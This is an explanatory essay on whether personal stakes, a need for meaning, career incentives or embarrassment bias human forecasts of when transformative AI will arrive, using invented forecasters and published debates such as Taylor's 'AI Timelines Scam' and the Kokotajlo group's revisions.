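# Motivated reasoning and personal meaning in forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

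## What the question asks and what would count as bias

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect on society. Many concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Others concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. Some forecasters have a large personal stake in the answer. They and their friends work on AI or its dangers, and they may regard this work as the most important thing they will ever do. That stake could affect the dates they give, but it is harder than it looks to say what evidence would show that it had.

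Nora, an invented forecaster, left civil engineering at 31 for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. She took a pay cut, and most of her close friends now do similar work. She thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within three years. She has a motive to believe AGI is that near, because her career change would then be well timed, whereas she could have stayed in engineering longer if AGI were forty years away. But neither the motive nor the early forecast shows that the motive influenced her estimate. She may have left engineering because she already thought AGI was close, and she may have had good evidence.

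Nora is an invested forecaster, someone whose purpose, identity, community or reputation depends on how and when AI develops. The term also covers people with a stake in transformative AI arriving late, such as a professor who has argued for twenty years that current methods cannot lead to AGI.

### One timeline, several dates

"50% within three years" is a single point on a timeline. The whole of it is a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to every possible date. Suppose that in December 2026 Nora fills in the rest, in simplified form:

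| Years from now | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives then | 10% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The mode, or single most likely date, is 2028, two years away. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2029, three years away. The mean is the sum of each number of years multiplied by its chance: 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8 years, or 2034. Half of that mean comes from the last column. If Nora moved that 10% from 40 years out to 90, the mean would rise to 13 years, but the mode and median would not change. If she gave any chance to AGI never arriving, the mean would have no finite value.

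Real timelines have this lopsided shape too. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave for when AI will be as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval (which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability) ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Confusing these figures can make a forecaster seem to have changed their mind when they haven't. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's group complained that several newspapers had compared its old mode with newer medians, which exaggerated how far its forecast had moved. A test for bias in a forecaster's revisions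 therefore has to compare medians with medians.

Forecasts must also refer to the same milestone to be comparable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is widely deployed; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. The gaps between them can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, though software spreads faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

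Small changes in definition can change the forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

Automation of AI research is another milestone, with sub-milestones of its own. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They separately forecast AI that outperforms top experts at every cognitive task. They also announced that their dates would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of them had already been assuming this, although their documentation implied the opposite. A forecaster who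 allows for a slowdown will give later dates, and that difference will not come from anyone's motives. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord counts both confusions among the common mistakes: using the same words for very different things, and forecasting what could happen instead of what will.

### How a wish can move a number

The standard account of how wishes affect conclusions comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and uses the methods she thinks most appropriate, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer and uses the memories, rules and methods most likely to produce it. Kunda counted both as motivated reasoning, but the term now usually means the directional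 kind, in which a wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how someone seeks, weighs or recalls evidence. This is also the meaning that matters for timelines.

On this account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they succeed. They don't realize that their search of memory was one-sided and that they might have built the opposite case had they wanted to. Psychologists call this the "illusion of objectivity".

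One set of experiments that Kunda helped run shows that motivation can shift people's beliefs about themselves, but only within limits. The experimenters selected extraverts and introverts, then led some of each to believe that extraversion was good for them and others to believe that introversion was. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when told that extraversion was good for them, but the extraverts rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did whichever message they heard. In related studies, people who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more of their own introverted episodes, and did so faster.

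If Nora reasons like this, she might pick the trend line that ends soonest from several defensible ones and find real reasons for the choice, but she will not persuade herself that AGI arrived last year. Seth Herd, who studied cognitive bias before moving into AI alignment, argues in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce, as it is when predicting the effects of AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have chosen their model's inputs with a subconscious lean towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Such a lean need not come from a wish, but a wish could affect a forecast through the same choice of inputs.

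Someone can study a subject hard and still have a directional goal. Kunda describes an experiment in which people watched a discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. Participants paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them, and liked them better, and the extra attention did not explain the extra liking. Kunda thought participants wanted to know what the person was like and also wanted the person to be nice. Nora may have similarly mixed reasons for reading every new AI paper.

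Critics in the 1970s argued that prior beliefs alone could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning. On this view, people reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions look plausible given what they already think. Kunda held that some of the later evidence is hard to explain this way. But the explanation is very hard to rule out for a single forecaster, whose beliefs and personal stake developed together.

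### Neighbouring ideas

Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that serves to protect one's standing in a valued group or one's picture of oneself. The term is from Dan Kahan, a legal scholar known for experiments on how political identity affects the reading of evidence. If all Nora's friends expect AGI soon, forecasting 2060 might lower her standing with them, even if she has never thought about the meaning of her life. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan warns that the charge of motivated reasoning is circular without a specific mechanism and evidence that it is at work. The charge then infers that someone holds a belief because it is useful to her from the mere fact that it is useful. Much of the discussion about why AI people believe what they believe has this form.

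Desirability bias means giving an outcome a higher probability because one wants it. It may push Nora's forecast in a different direction from her need for purpose. She is afraid of AGI, so wishful thinking about the world would make her date later, while wishful thinking about having chosen the right life would make it earlier. Anyone who says that forecasters "believe what they want" has to specify which desire they mean. Believing that an event is likely can also make people want it more. In a 1960 experiment that Kunda cites, people who became persuaded that certain events were likely then came to see those events as more desirable. A survey in which enthusiasts give early dates is therefore weak evidence that enthusiasm produced the dates.

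Several other things can put a number in the wrong place, or make it look that way:

- Plain error. Nora misreads a chart, or trusts a bad data set. She would have made the same mistake as a civil engineer.
- Strategic exaggeration. Privately she thinks 15%, but she says 50% because she wants a minister to act. Her belief is fine and her statement is false. Sarma and colleagues raise a version of this for prediction markets, where people with money in AI may have reason to push prices around.
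- A selection effect, which is a difference between groups that comes from who joined or whom the surveyors asked, with no change in anyone's reasoning.

These distinctions are not always clear. *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation*, a review of the research, describes identity-protective cognition as often deliberate, a way to avoid exclusion or reprisals, which makes it similar to strategy. Forecasters themselves also conflate bias with selection. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, recalls in the AI Futures Project post that he used to discount the views of people in AI safety because they were "biased toward / selected for short timelines". These are different claims, because bias would mean that these people reason badly about dates, while each of them may reason perfectly well if they were only selected for short timelines.

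### Meaning apart from money

Personal meaning, the sense that one's life has purpose and matters, can give someone a stake in a forecast apart from income or career advantage. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer trained in mathematics and computer science describes already having or expecting wealth, fun, respect and power. The writer still wanted "cosmic significance", which a threat from AI to the whole future offered. The writer calls this fertile ground for motivated reasoning. This is only one person's testimony, but it shows how the motive could operate in someone who would not be swayed by money.

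Nora's financial and personal stakes pointed in opposite directions when she changed jobs, since money would have kept her in engineering. They may have converged since, because her salary now depends on donors who think the problem is urgent. Outsiders can look up a researcher's shares in an AI company, but not how much of Nora's sense of purpose depends on the 2029 date. The two kinds of stake may also need different remedies. Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* lists whether money can neutralise politically motivated reasoning as an unsettled question, so we can't assume that a cash prize for accuracy would cancel a non-financial stake.

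### Wrong forecasts and biased ones

Nora gave a 50% chance that 2029 would end without AGI, so that outcome would not refute her. If AGI arrives in 2028, that would not clear her of bias either, because a biased forecaster can be lucky. Judging her requires many forecasts and a way to score them.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which Nora gives 70%, about 70% should happen. The Brier score measures accuracy more generally. Take the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over the questions. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Here are Nora and Tom, a former colleague who stayed in engineering, on four invented questions about whether AI would pass a given test by a given date:

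| Question | Outcome | Nora | Squared gap | Tom | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.36 |
| B | yes (1) | 70% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.04 |
| C | no (0) | 60% | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |
| D | no (0) | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | 50% yes | 60% | 0.125 | 40% | 0.125 |

Nora and Tom have identical Brier scores. But Nora's probabilities averaged 60% when half the events happened, so she leaned ten points towards AI arriving early, and Tom leaned ten points towards late. A Brier score alone can't show a lean, because squaring an error removes its sign. Four questions are also too few to establish a lean. If question C had gone the other way, 75% of the events would have happened, and Nora's 60% average would have looked too cautious.

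Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, distinguish bias in psychology from bias in statistics. In statistics, an estimation method is biased if its errors do not average out to zero, whatever the cause. The accusation against Nora requires a repeated error in one direction that also varies with the forecaster's stake in the outcome. If engineers, activists and bystanders all give dates five years too early, the stake does not explain the error. Invested forecasters who give earlier dates than everyone else have made no error if they turn out to be right.

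Nora's forecast would look biased if she had written down a median of 2050 before she left engineering and lowered it to 2029 within a year of the move, while people who followed the same news without changing jobs hardly changed theirs. It would also look biased if she picked apart every study that points to a late date but accepted equally weak ones that point to an early date. Comparing her with superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, would be of limited help. They usually have less at stake than Nora, but they also tend to know less about AI, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise matters more here. Forecasts of AGI's arrival have not yet been scored, and good calibration on next year's benchmark results may not carry over to them.

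There are four main views of what goes on in cases like Nora's:

- A need for meaning pulls dates early, because work on AI matters most if AI is about to change everything.
- Other motives, such as the fear of looking foolish or the wish for an ordinary future, pull dates late.
- People who already expect AI soon are the ones who go to work on it, so selection produces the pattern without any motive.
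- Whatever the forecaster's motives, they say little about whether the forecast is true.

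## The view that a need for meaning pulls forecasts early

According to this view, AI gives some forecasters a purpose they would otherwise lack, and the purpose seems greater the sooner they expect AI to arrive. Some people in the industry also see a need for purpose. Christianity Today quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that the excitement about AGI sometimes looks to him like "misplaced religious impulses" in people who grew up without religion. In June 2026 Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, spoke of a "purpose" shaped void among both supporters and opponents of AI. But a person can find purpose in AI and still expect it in 2060, so the argument that a need for purpose makes forecasts too early requires several more steps.

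### The argument in four premises

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

1. The forecaster has a personal stake in when AI arrives.
2. An early date serves that stake better than a late one.
3. The evidence leaves enough room for a careful person to reach an early date.
4. The wish for an early date does in fact move the estimate.

If all of this is true of most invested forecasters, and nothing pushes them equally hard the other way, their dates will on average be earlier than the evidence supports.

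In some cases the personal stake is easy to show. Shullenberger (2026) recounts in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing later drew many people into AI safety, called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life" when he was a teenager. Yudkowsky has since turned against building such systems, but AI has remained his life's work, so someone can have this kind of stake without liking AI. The essayist who wanted "cosmic significance" had a similar stake.

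On this view, an early date may serve the need for meaning better because it gives people a reason to commit now. The journalist Sigal Samuel, whom Christianity Today also quotes, summarises AI's devotees as believing that life as we know it may end soon, so we need to bet on something that can save us, and since so much is at stake we should bet everything. This reasoning depends heavily on time being short. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 can care about it a great deal without reorganising her life around it this year.

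The evidence leaves forecasters room for choice. Suppose that in December 2026 AI can finish tasks that take a skilled person one working day. To extend the trend to AGI, Nora has to choose what length of task would count as AGI and how long that length takes to double. If she picks 32 working days and a doubling every four months, the five doublings take 20 months and AGI arrives in August 2028. If she picks 1,024 working days (about four years of work) and a doubling every twelve months, the ten doublings take ten years and AGI arrives in December 2036. The figures are invented, but forecasters do face choices like these. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project added a disclaimer to its *AI 2027* timelines forecast, acknowledging that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

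The remaining claim, that the wish changes the estimate, is much harder to establish. Kunda's experiments make it plausible, but a forecaster who picked 32 days and four months may have had good reasons for both.

Three years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, the forecaster Eli Lifland listed everything that made him reluctant to believe in short timelines and high risk, and sorted the list by whether each item ought to affect his beliefs (*Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk*, 2022). He had been interested in machine learning before he discovered effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it seemed suspicious to him that AI then turned out to be the most important problem in the world. He also wondered whether it was a coincidence that people who love mathematics had concluded that the way to save the world was to think about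 mathematics.

Then he noticed that he also distrusted non-experts who worried about AI, because he thought they didn't know enough, so he had a reason to discount anyone who was worried. He decided that neither suspicion should count for much, though he later added a reader's point that experts and novices alike might be drawn to AI because it is fun. Most of the other personal feelings on his list made him less willing to believe in near-term AI. His audit is therefore weak support for the view, but it isn't strong evidence against it either. If Kunda is right that people don't notice their own one-sided searches, even an honest list of motives may omit the ones that matter.

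### Five motives and the dates they favour

The argument usually refers to "meaning" in general, but the wishes that people put under that heading favour different dates.

The most obvious motive is the hope of escaping death. Farrell's *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025) reviews a book by the science writer Adam Becker, which begins with Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity, including immortality. Kritik Bakis' *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* quotes Becker as writing, "Hasten the Singularity, and you can ignore death itself." The singularity is the point at which machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. Religion News Service's *Is a Secular Religion Propelling the AI Race* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has invested tens of millions of dollars in longevity research.

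People with this hope have reason to favour any date comfortably before their own death. Nora is in her thirties and can expect to live another fifty years, so for her own sake 2060 would do almost as well as 2029. Her father is 78 and is unlikely to live until 2060, so the earlier date would be much better for him. If this motive matters, older forecasters should give earlier dates than younger ones, which is roughly the Maes-Garreau law. The motive should also have little effect on people who think advanced AI will probably kill them.

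Someone who wishes to live at history's decisive moment would favour a different range of dates. If AGI arrives next month, Nora will have had almost no time to do work that matters, and if it arrives in 2090, other people will do the work that counts. Effective altruists sometimes speak of "the most important century", which would include 2090, but living in an important century wouldn't make Nora herself important. Her ideal date is perhaps five to twenty years away, late enough for her to accomplish something and early enough that nobody can do it after her.

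O'Sullivan explains the same range differently in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay from December 2025. He observes that people have kept predicting AGI within five to twenty years since the middle of the last century, and that the window moves forward as the years pass. He thinks the window persists because it is near enough to justify huge investment and far enough away to put off accountability. This explanation is based on companies' interests, and O'Sullivan offers no data on how many forecasts fall inside the window. But neither money nor a need for significance easily explains the shortest timelines, since a median three years away, like Nora's, is earlier than either motive would lead us to expect.

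Belonging to a community pulls a person's forecast towards the date the community holds. In *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic describes the people who keep predicting near-term AGI as insular, intolerant of disagreement and more like a niche subculture than a scientific community. If that is right, a member who said 2060 would suffer socially. Because the pressure is towards agreement, it would pull members' forecasts later if the group's leading figures moved to 2040. It would be strongest among people who depend on the group for friends and work, and might be reversed in people who enjoy dissent. Lifland reports that agreeing with the received ranking of AI risk as the top problem felt boring to him, and that coming up with a contrarian view would have been more fun.

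Vindication is an odd motive for a pessimist. Lifland, who calls himself competitive and likes being proved right, pointed out that people who predict doom can only be embarrassed. Everyone will see if they are wrong, and they will have almost no time to say so if they are right. Someone who expects AI to go well can enjoy having been right, provided that AGI arrives while she is alive and people still remember her prediction. Once Nora has publicly said 2029, this motive gives her a reason to favour 2029 rather than just any early date, since AGI in 2027 would also make her look a little wrong. A professor who publicly said "not before 2070" would have the same reason to favour a late date.

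The last motive, relief from ordinary obligations, comes closest to favouring the earliest possible date. A critic in The Spectator, in *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, describes otherwise intelligent people who argue that there is no point in having children or planning much for the future because everyone is going to die. Someone who is sure of AGI by 2029 can stop paying into a pension and put off difficult decisions, whereas a date of 2060 would leave them with decades of ordinary life to arrange.

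The psychologist Steven Pinker has cited some evidence that people who expect disaster tend to have a narrower sense of duty. The passage, from *Enlightenment Now* (2018), appears in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, a majority of respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the world's grim future meant focusing on themselves and those they loved. But people may first come to expect disaster and then give up on wider obligations, which would explain the result at least as well as the opposite order. Pinker used the survey to warn about the effects of talk of doom. Some obligations are also things that people want. Lifland had wanted children for as long as he could remember, and he found it hard to accept that AI might be the most likely reason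 for them to die young.

Most of these motives give a forecaster a reason to prefer 2035 to 2090, but far fewer give her one to prefer 2028 to 2035. Much of the current argument about timelines, however, is over differences of that smaller size.

### Taylor's argument about incentives

People sometimes confuse the argument about meaning with one that Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made in "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019). She argued that the AI world puts steady pressure on people to give short timelines, partly because a near date attracts money and attention. She took the hostile replies to Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, as a sign that the field discouraged doubt. To show that the effect was large, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the singularity within ten years.

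Taylor didn't think the pressure required deliberate fraud, though the word "scam" suggests it. In the discussion that followed, she said she didn't know how conscious the financier Bernie Madoff was of lying, only that he had run a pyramid scheme. She said such arrangements often work because the people in them don't look too closely. She also accepted that there was some pressure towards mainstream opinions, including longer timelines. Others in the discussion disagreed about which pressure was stronger.

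Taylor's claim is about what an organisation or a field rewards, and a forecaster who found no meaning in AI could still respond to those rewards. The two explanations lead to different predictions if the rewards change. Suppose Nora's donors announced that they would fund only people who expected AGI after 2050. On Taylor's account, timelines in Nora's field should lengthen, because some people would adjust and others would lose their funding. If Nora's date depends on her need for the work to matter, she should keep her forecast and look for another donor. A retired engineer with a good pension and no audience would get none of the rewards Taylor describes for predicting short timelines, but could still want to be living at the most important time in history.

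Taylor said that she would have written a substantially different post, or none at all, if she had thought the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon had merit. So she was using the incentives behind the forecasts to explain why people accepted arguments she had already judged to be poor, not to infer that the forecasts were wrong. Someone who thinks the arguments are good does not need incentives to explain why people accept them.

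### Comparisons with religion

Much of the recent writing in support of this view compares belief in AGI to religious belief. *The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022) imagines a man who announces that God is coming to earth and that everyone will face heaven or destruction depending on how well they have prepared. Briggs thought the case for worrying about AI sounded much the same and was about as likely to be wrong. Lifland had noticed the same pattern and gave it a little weight, but observed that successful start-ups also have some features of cults.

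Briggs's messenger is vague about when God will arrive. It could be in 20 years, or in 100, 200 or more. In 2022, many people in AI safety talked more like this than as if they had a firm date. But the comparison with religion can tell us only so much about whether a need for meaning pulls forecasts early, because a story can have a saviour, an apocalypse and a paradise and still be set two centuries from now.

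Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, applies the comparison to a specific date. Elon Musk had predicted that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn first took this as an economic forecast from a man with unusual access to AI companies, then decided it was a religious vision of an ideal future, like the lion lying down with the lamb. That would help explain why the prediction contains so little economics. But Kahn also quotes the investor Peter Thiel's description of Musk as "a grandmaster of sales". Musk could have named a near date as a sales pitch, so the prediction alone doesn't show whether he needs to believe it.

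In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (Bucar, 2026), published in TIME, Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, uses the word "eschatology" for a person's beliefs about where things are heading and what that implies for the present. She argues that such beliefs shape ethics, because what people think is coming determines what they feel obliged to do today. On this account, Nora feels that she must work on AGI because she expects it soon. The view that a need for meaning pulls forecasts early requires the opposite causal order, with the sense of obligation influencing the date. Both could happen in the same person, but evidence for one doesn't support the other. Bucar also applies the term to ordinary political hopes, such as a socialist's belief in a future with free childcare, so having an eschatology doesn't distinguish Nora from people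 who have no interest in AI.

O'Sullivan uses religious language more harshly. He calls the leaders of AI companies prophets, and compares early writing on superintelligence to medieval theology, "brilliant and intricate" but disconnected from how AI was developing. However, he attributes the spread of belief in AGI mostly to power and profit, and treats a lack of meaning as a secondary explanation. He argues that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from present harms and makes the companies look indispensable.

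According to Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, the hope of escaping the body and mortality has been present in the field since the invention of binary mathematics in the nineteenth century. If so, the hope was already there when most researchers thought AGI was many decades away. A hope that has stayed roughly constant for so long can't by itself explain why a forecaster's median moved from 2050 to 2030.

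People in the industry tend to find the comparison with religion overdone. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026), chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, describes a running joke at parties that AI researchers are "building God". She says that nobody she has met means it literally, although outsiders sometimes hear it as a sign of spiritual lack. Her job gives her a reason to play this down. But people also accuse many other groups of following a secular religion. The historian Thomas Moynihan notes in Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that opponents of climate science call its scientists fanatics, and conservatives call "woke" politics a faith. Because the accusation is so common, it is not much use for telling whose forecasts are biased.

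Pinker's dispute with Scott Alexander, the blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, shows how quickly such explanations become personal. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, and that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker replied that the accusation puzzled him and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. His November piece, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), began with what he saw as the absurdity of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which an AI releases biological weapons in 2030, rather than with its authors' needs. Alexander estimates a 25 to 30% chance that AI will kill everyone, and Pinker called such numbers "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). The phrase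 suggests that the number comes from a feeling, which is a weaker claim than that Alexander wants it to be high. The number is also a probability of extinction, not a date.

### The forecaster who dreads the outcome

The claim that an early date serves the forecaster's wishes looks weakest when the forecaster expects AI to kill everyone. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes his statement that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction this decade above ten percent.

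Coxon insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt", and said that senior people voice more fear in private than to the press. If they do, that is evidence against strategic exaggeration but not against motivated reasoning. A simpler difficulty for the view is that an early date can be bad news for the person forecasting it. Suppose Nora came to think that AGI would certainly be fatal. She would then expect to lose 31 more years of life if it arrived in 2029 than if it arrived in 2060, and safety researchers would have 31 fewer years to find a solution. It is hard to see what she would gain from believing the earlier date. People in this position often say they would be delighted to be wrong.

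Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a reply to this. There are two ways of being wrong, and a person may welcome one and resist the other. Imagine that Nora receives one of two messages:

- Governments have agreed to a strict and enforceable halt, and AGI will not arrive before 2060. Her forecast was sensible when she made it, and the world changed.
- The trend she relied on never pointed to 2029. She misread it, the mistake was visible at the time, and several people had told her so.

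Either message means she will probably live decades longer than she expected. She could celebrate the halt, but the error would mean that she had left engineering because of a mistake her friends shared, and that she reasons less well than she thought. Violet Hour suggests that such news is especially painful for people who identify with their ability to think carefully or with the unusual merits of their community. Someone replying to the post added that careers and reputations can also depend on a pessimistic belief, so a person might consciously hope for the better outcome while being biased toward believing in the worse one.

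A person can dread an outcome and still need her judgement of it to have been reasonable. This answers the objection that nobody wants to die, and it leads to a specific prediction. We would expect Nora to lengthen her timeline fairly easily when the reason is a new event, such as a treaty or a chip shortage, but reluctantly when the reason is that her old argument was bad. If she resists both reasons equally, or accepts both equally, the need to have been reasonable does not explain why she keeps her date.

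But the reply explains much less than the original argument set out to, because it gives a reason to keep an early date but none to adopt one. It applies just as well to the professor who rejects current methods and would have to admit a long error if they led to AGI. Violet Hour doesn't claim that pessimists reason worse than optimists, and notes that there are plenty of incentives to believe rosier things. Coxon's public resignation over the danger gave him a strong interest in having judged it correctly, but he resigned because of that judgement, so the interest can't have produced the judgement.

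## The view that other motives pull forecasts late

An early date can also be unwelcome to a forecaster, because it may make her look foolish or threaten a skill that took her years to learn. If she wants to avoid these outcomes, her forecast may be later than the evidence supports. This view is compatible with some forecasters wanting AI to arrive soon, but many who hold it think the wish for a late date is more common, especially outside the small world of AI safety.

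### Embarrassment and the memory of past hype

Fear of looking like a crank probably affects people who need outsiders to take them seriously, such as academics, civil servants and foundation staff. It pulls their forecasts towards what their respectable colleagues consider sober, which for most of the history of AI meant many decades away or no date at all. Nora may tell her old engineering colleagues "perhaps in my lifetime" because "2029" would make them stare. The fear biases her reasoning only if she starts to distrust an argument for 2029 because the date would sound foolish to them.

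People in AI safety have argued about whether this happened at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of their field. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky alleged that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the foundation based its grants on poorly founded beliefs, including a median forecast that AGI was at least 30 years away. He asked insiders to correct him. A commenter passed on a rumour that academics had told the foundation's staff that Yudkowsky's own institute was full of cranks, and that the staff feared that associating with it would hurt their credibility. The rumour concerns whom the foundation associated with, not when it expected AGI.

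Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by people close to the foundation. The hosts took short timelines seriously but wanted to keep this quiet, because they thought others would hear that AI was important and miss the warning that it was dangerous. This motive is strategic and differs from the fear of looking foolish, but either one would make the public forecasts of those years later than the private ones.

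Researchers who remember earlier collapses in funding have a more specific reason for caution. AI has been through several "winters", in which money and interest disappeared after the technology fell short of what was promised. To show that promises of powerful AI attract money, Taylor's essay on the "AI timelines scam" described the Fifth Generation project, which Japan's government began in 1982. The project cost about $400 million, and most observers regard it as a failure. The same history gives researchers who saw funding disappear a reason never to make such promises again. One participant in the discussion of her essay said that many researchers, particularly those who had lived through the winters, saw long timelines as the scientifically respectable view and worried about what would happen to the field when the hype ended.

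This motive gives researchers a reason to forecast useful tools soon and AGI far off. If it affects their forecasts, older AI researchers should give later dates than younger ones, whereas the hope of escaping death should make older people's dates earlier. However, a later date from an older researcher wouldn't establish the motive, because someone who has seen two AI booms fail also has a sound reason to doubt a third.

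### Reputations, skills and a familiar future

Gary Marcus, the critic of deep learning whose treatment Taylor complained about, has a public reputation that depends on the limits of current AI. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (2024), the journalist Casey Newton reports that Marcus emailed him because he had written about a possible slowdown in AI progress without citing Marcus's earlier predictions of one. Marcus's reputation would suffer if today's methods turned out to be enough, but he could forecast an early date without risking it, as long as he expected some other method to be needed. He told Newton that AI will definitely improve, and that if generative AI does, it will probably need more than additional data and computing power. One of the AI researchers whom Taylor had quoted complained that Marcus was too optimistic about AGI in the fairly near future.

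Newton also thought it was "fun" to be a sceptic. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus answered that it had mostly brought him ridicule from leading figures in the field and hate mail from their followers. If so, that counts against the idea that he holds his position for an easy life, though he may still have a lot invested in it by now.

Many more people have a similar stake because they work in a skilled profession. Tom, Nora's former colleague, has spent fifteen years learning to judge whether a bridge design will work. He is 36 and hopes to retire at 65, so any date after 2055 would let his skill stay valuable until he retires. He could also keep believing that it will stay valuable, without changing his general timeline, by deciding that AI will take over calculation but not judgement. If this motive is strong, people should give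 later dates for the automation of their own work than outsiders with the same information. But they may also give later dates because they know more about what their work involves.

For other people, a belief about human beings in general is at stake. In a 2023 interview, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), described losing such a belief. He had always thought that machines could match human intelligence in principle, but the goal had seemed too distant to worry about. Once he came to think that AI might soon eclipse humanity, he found the collapse of his core beliefs traumatic and said it made him feel diminished.

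His distress shows how much a late date can matter to someone's view of what people are, but not that he expected a late date in order to protect that view. Plenty of his colleagues also expected a late date without being so attached to it. He also changed his mind, though it was painful, which fits Kunda's finding that people can believe what they want only as far as the evidence allows.

Almost everyone has some reason to want a familiar future. Parents expect their children to need the education they are paying for, and people with mortgages expect to have salaries. This motive usually produces a vague forecast, such as "not for a long time", because assigning a probability to every year would mean giving some to the next five. Newton accused people who dismiss AI of taking "a kind of phony comfort" in the idea that it will all go away. But his article mostly presents evidence that AI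 is useful and potentially dangerous, so the claim about comfort is his guess about why others disagree. That guess fits Marcus poorly, because he wants a dedicated regulator for AI and evidently isn't at ease about the technology.

AI researchers may find it comfortable to say that AGI is very far off but that narrower AI will have profound effects. A participant in the discussion of Taylor's essay pointed out that this position lets them keep most of the prestige of working on something important without having to think about the dangers of AGI.

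### Alexander's reply to Taylor

In the comments on Taylor's essay, Scott Alexander objected that she could have written "an equally compelling essay" about bias towards long timelines, or towards almost anything else. He asked her to imagine someone calling the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and campaign advertisements lead Americans to support it. That person would have to ask whether the same influences also lead people to support the Republicans, and which party benefits more. Alexander argued that evidence you could find whether or not a claim was true shouldn't change your view of it. He suggested surveying AI researchers on what they would feel uncomfortable saying, since their answers might show whether the pressure towards short or long timelines was stronger.

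Taylor replied that she couldn't have written an equally compelling essay for the other side without lying. She said that courts still hear cases even though a lawyer could argue for anything, because some cases turn out to be stronger than others. She admitted that she couldn't rule out an equally strong case for a bias towards late dates. But if someone made that case, the pressures she had described would still exist.

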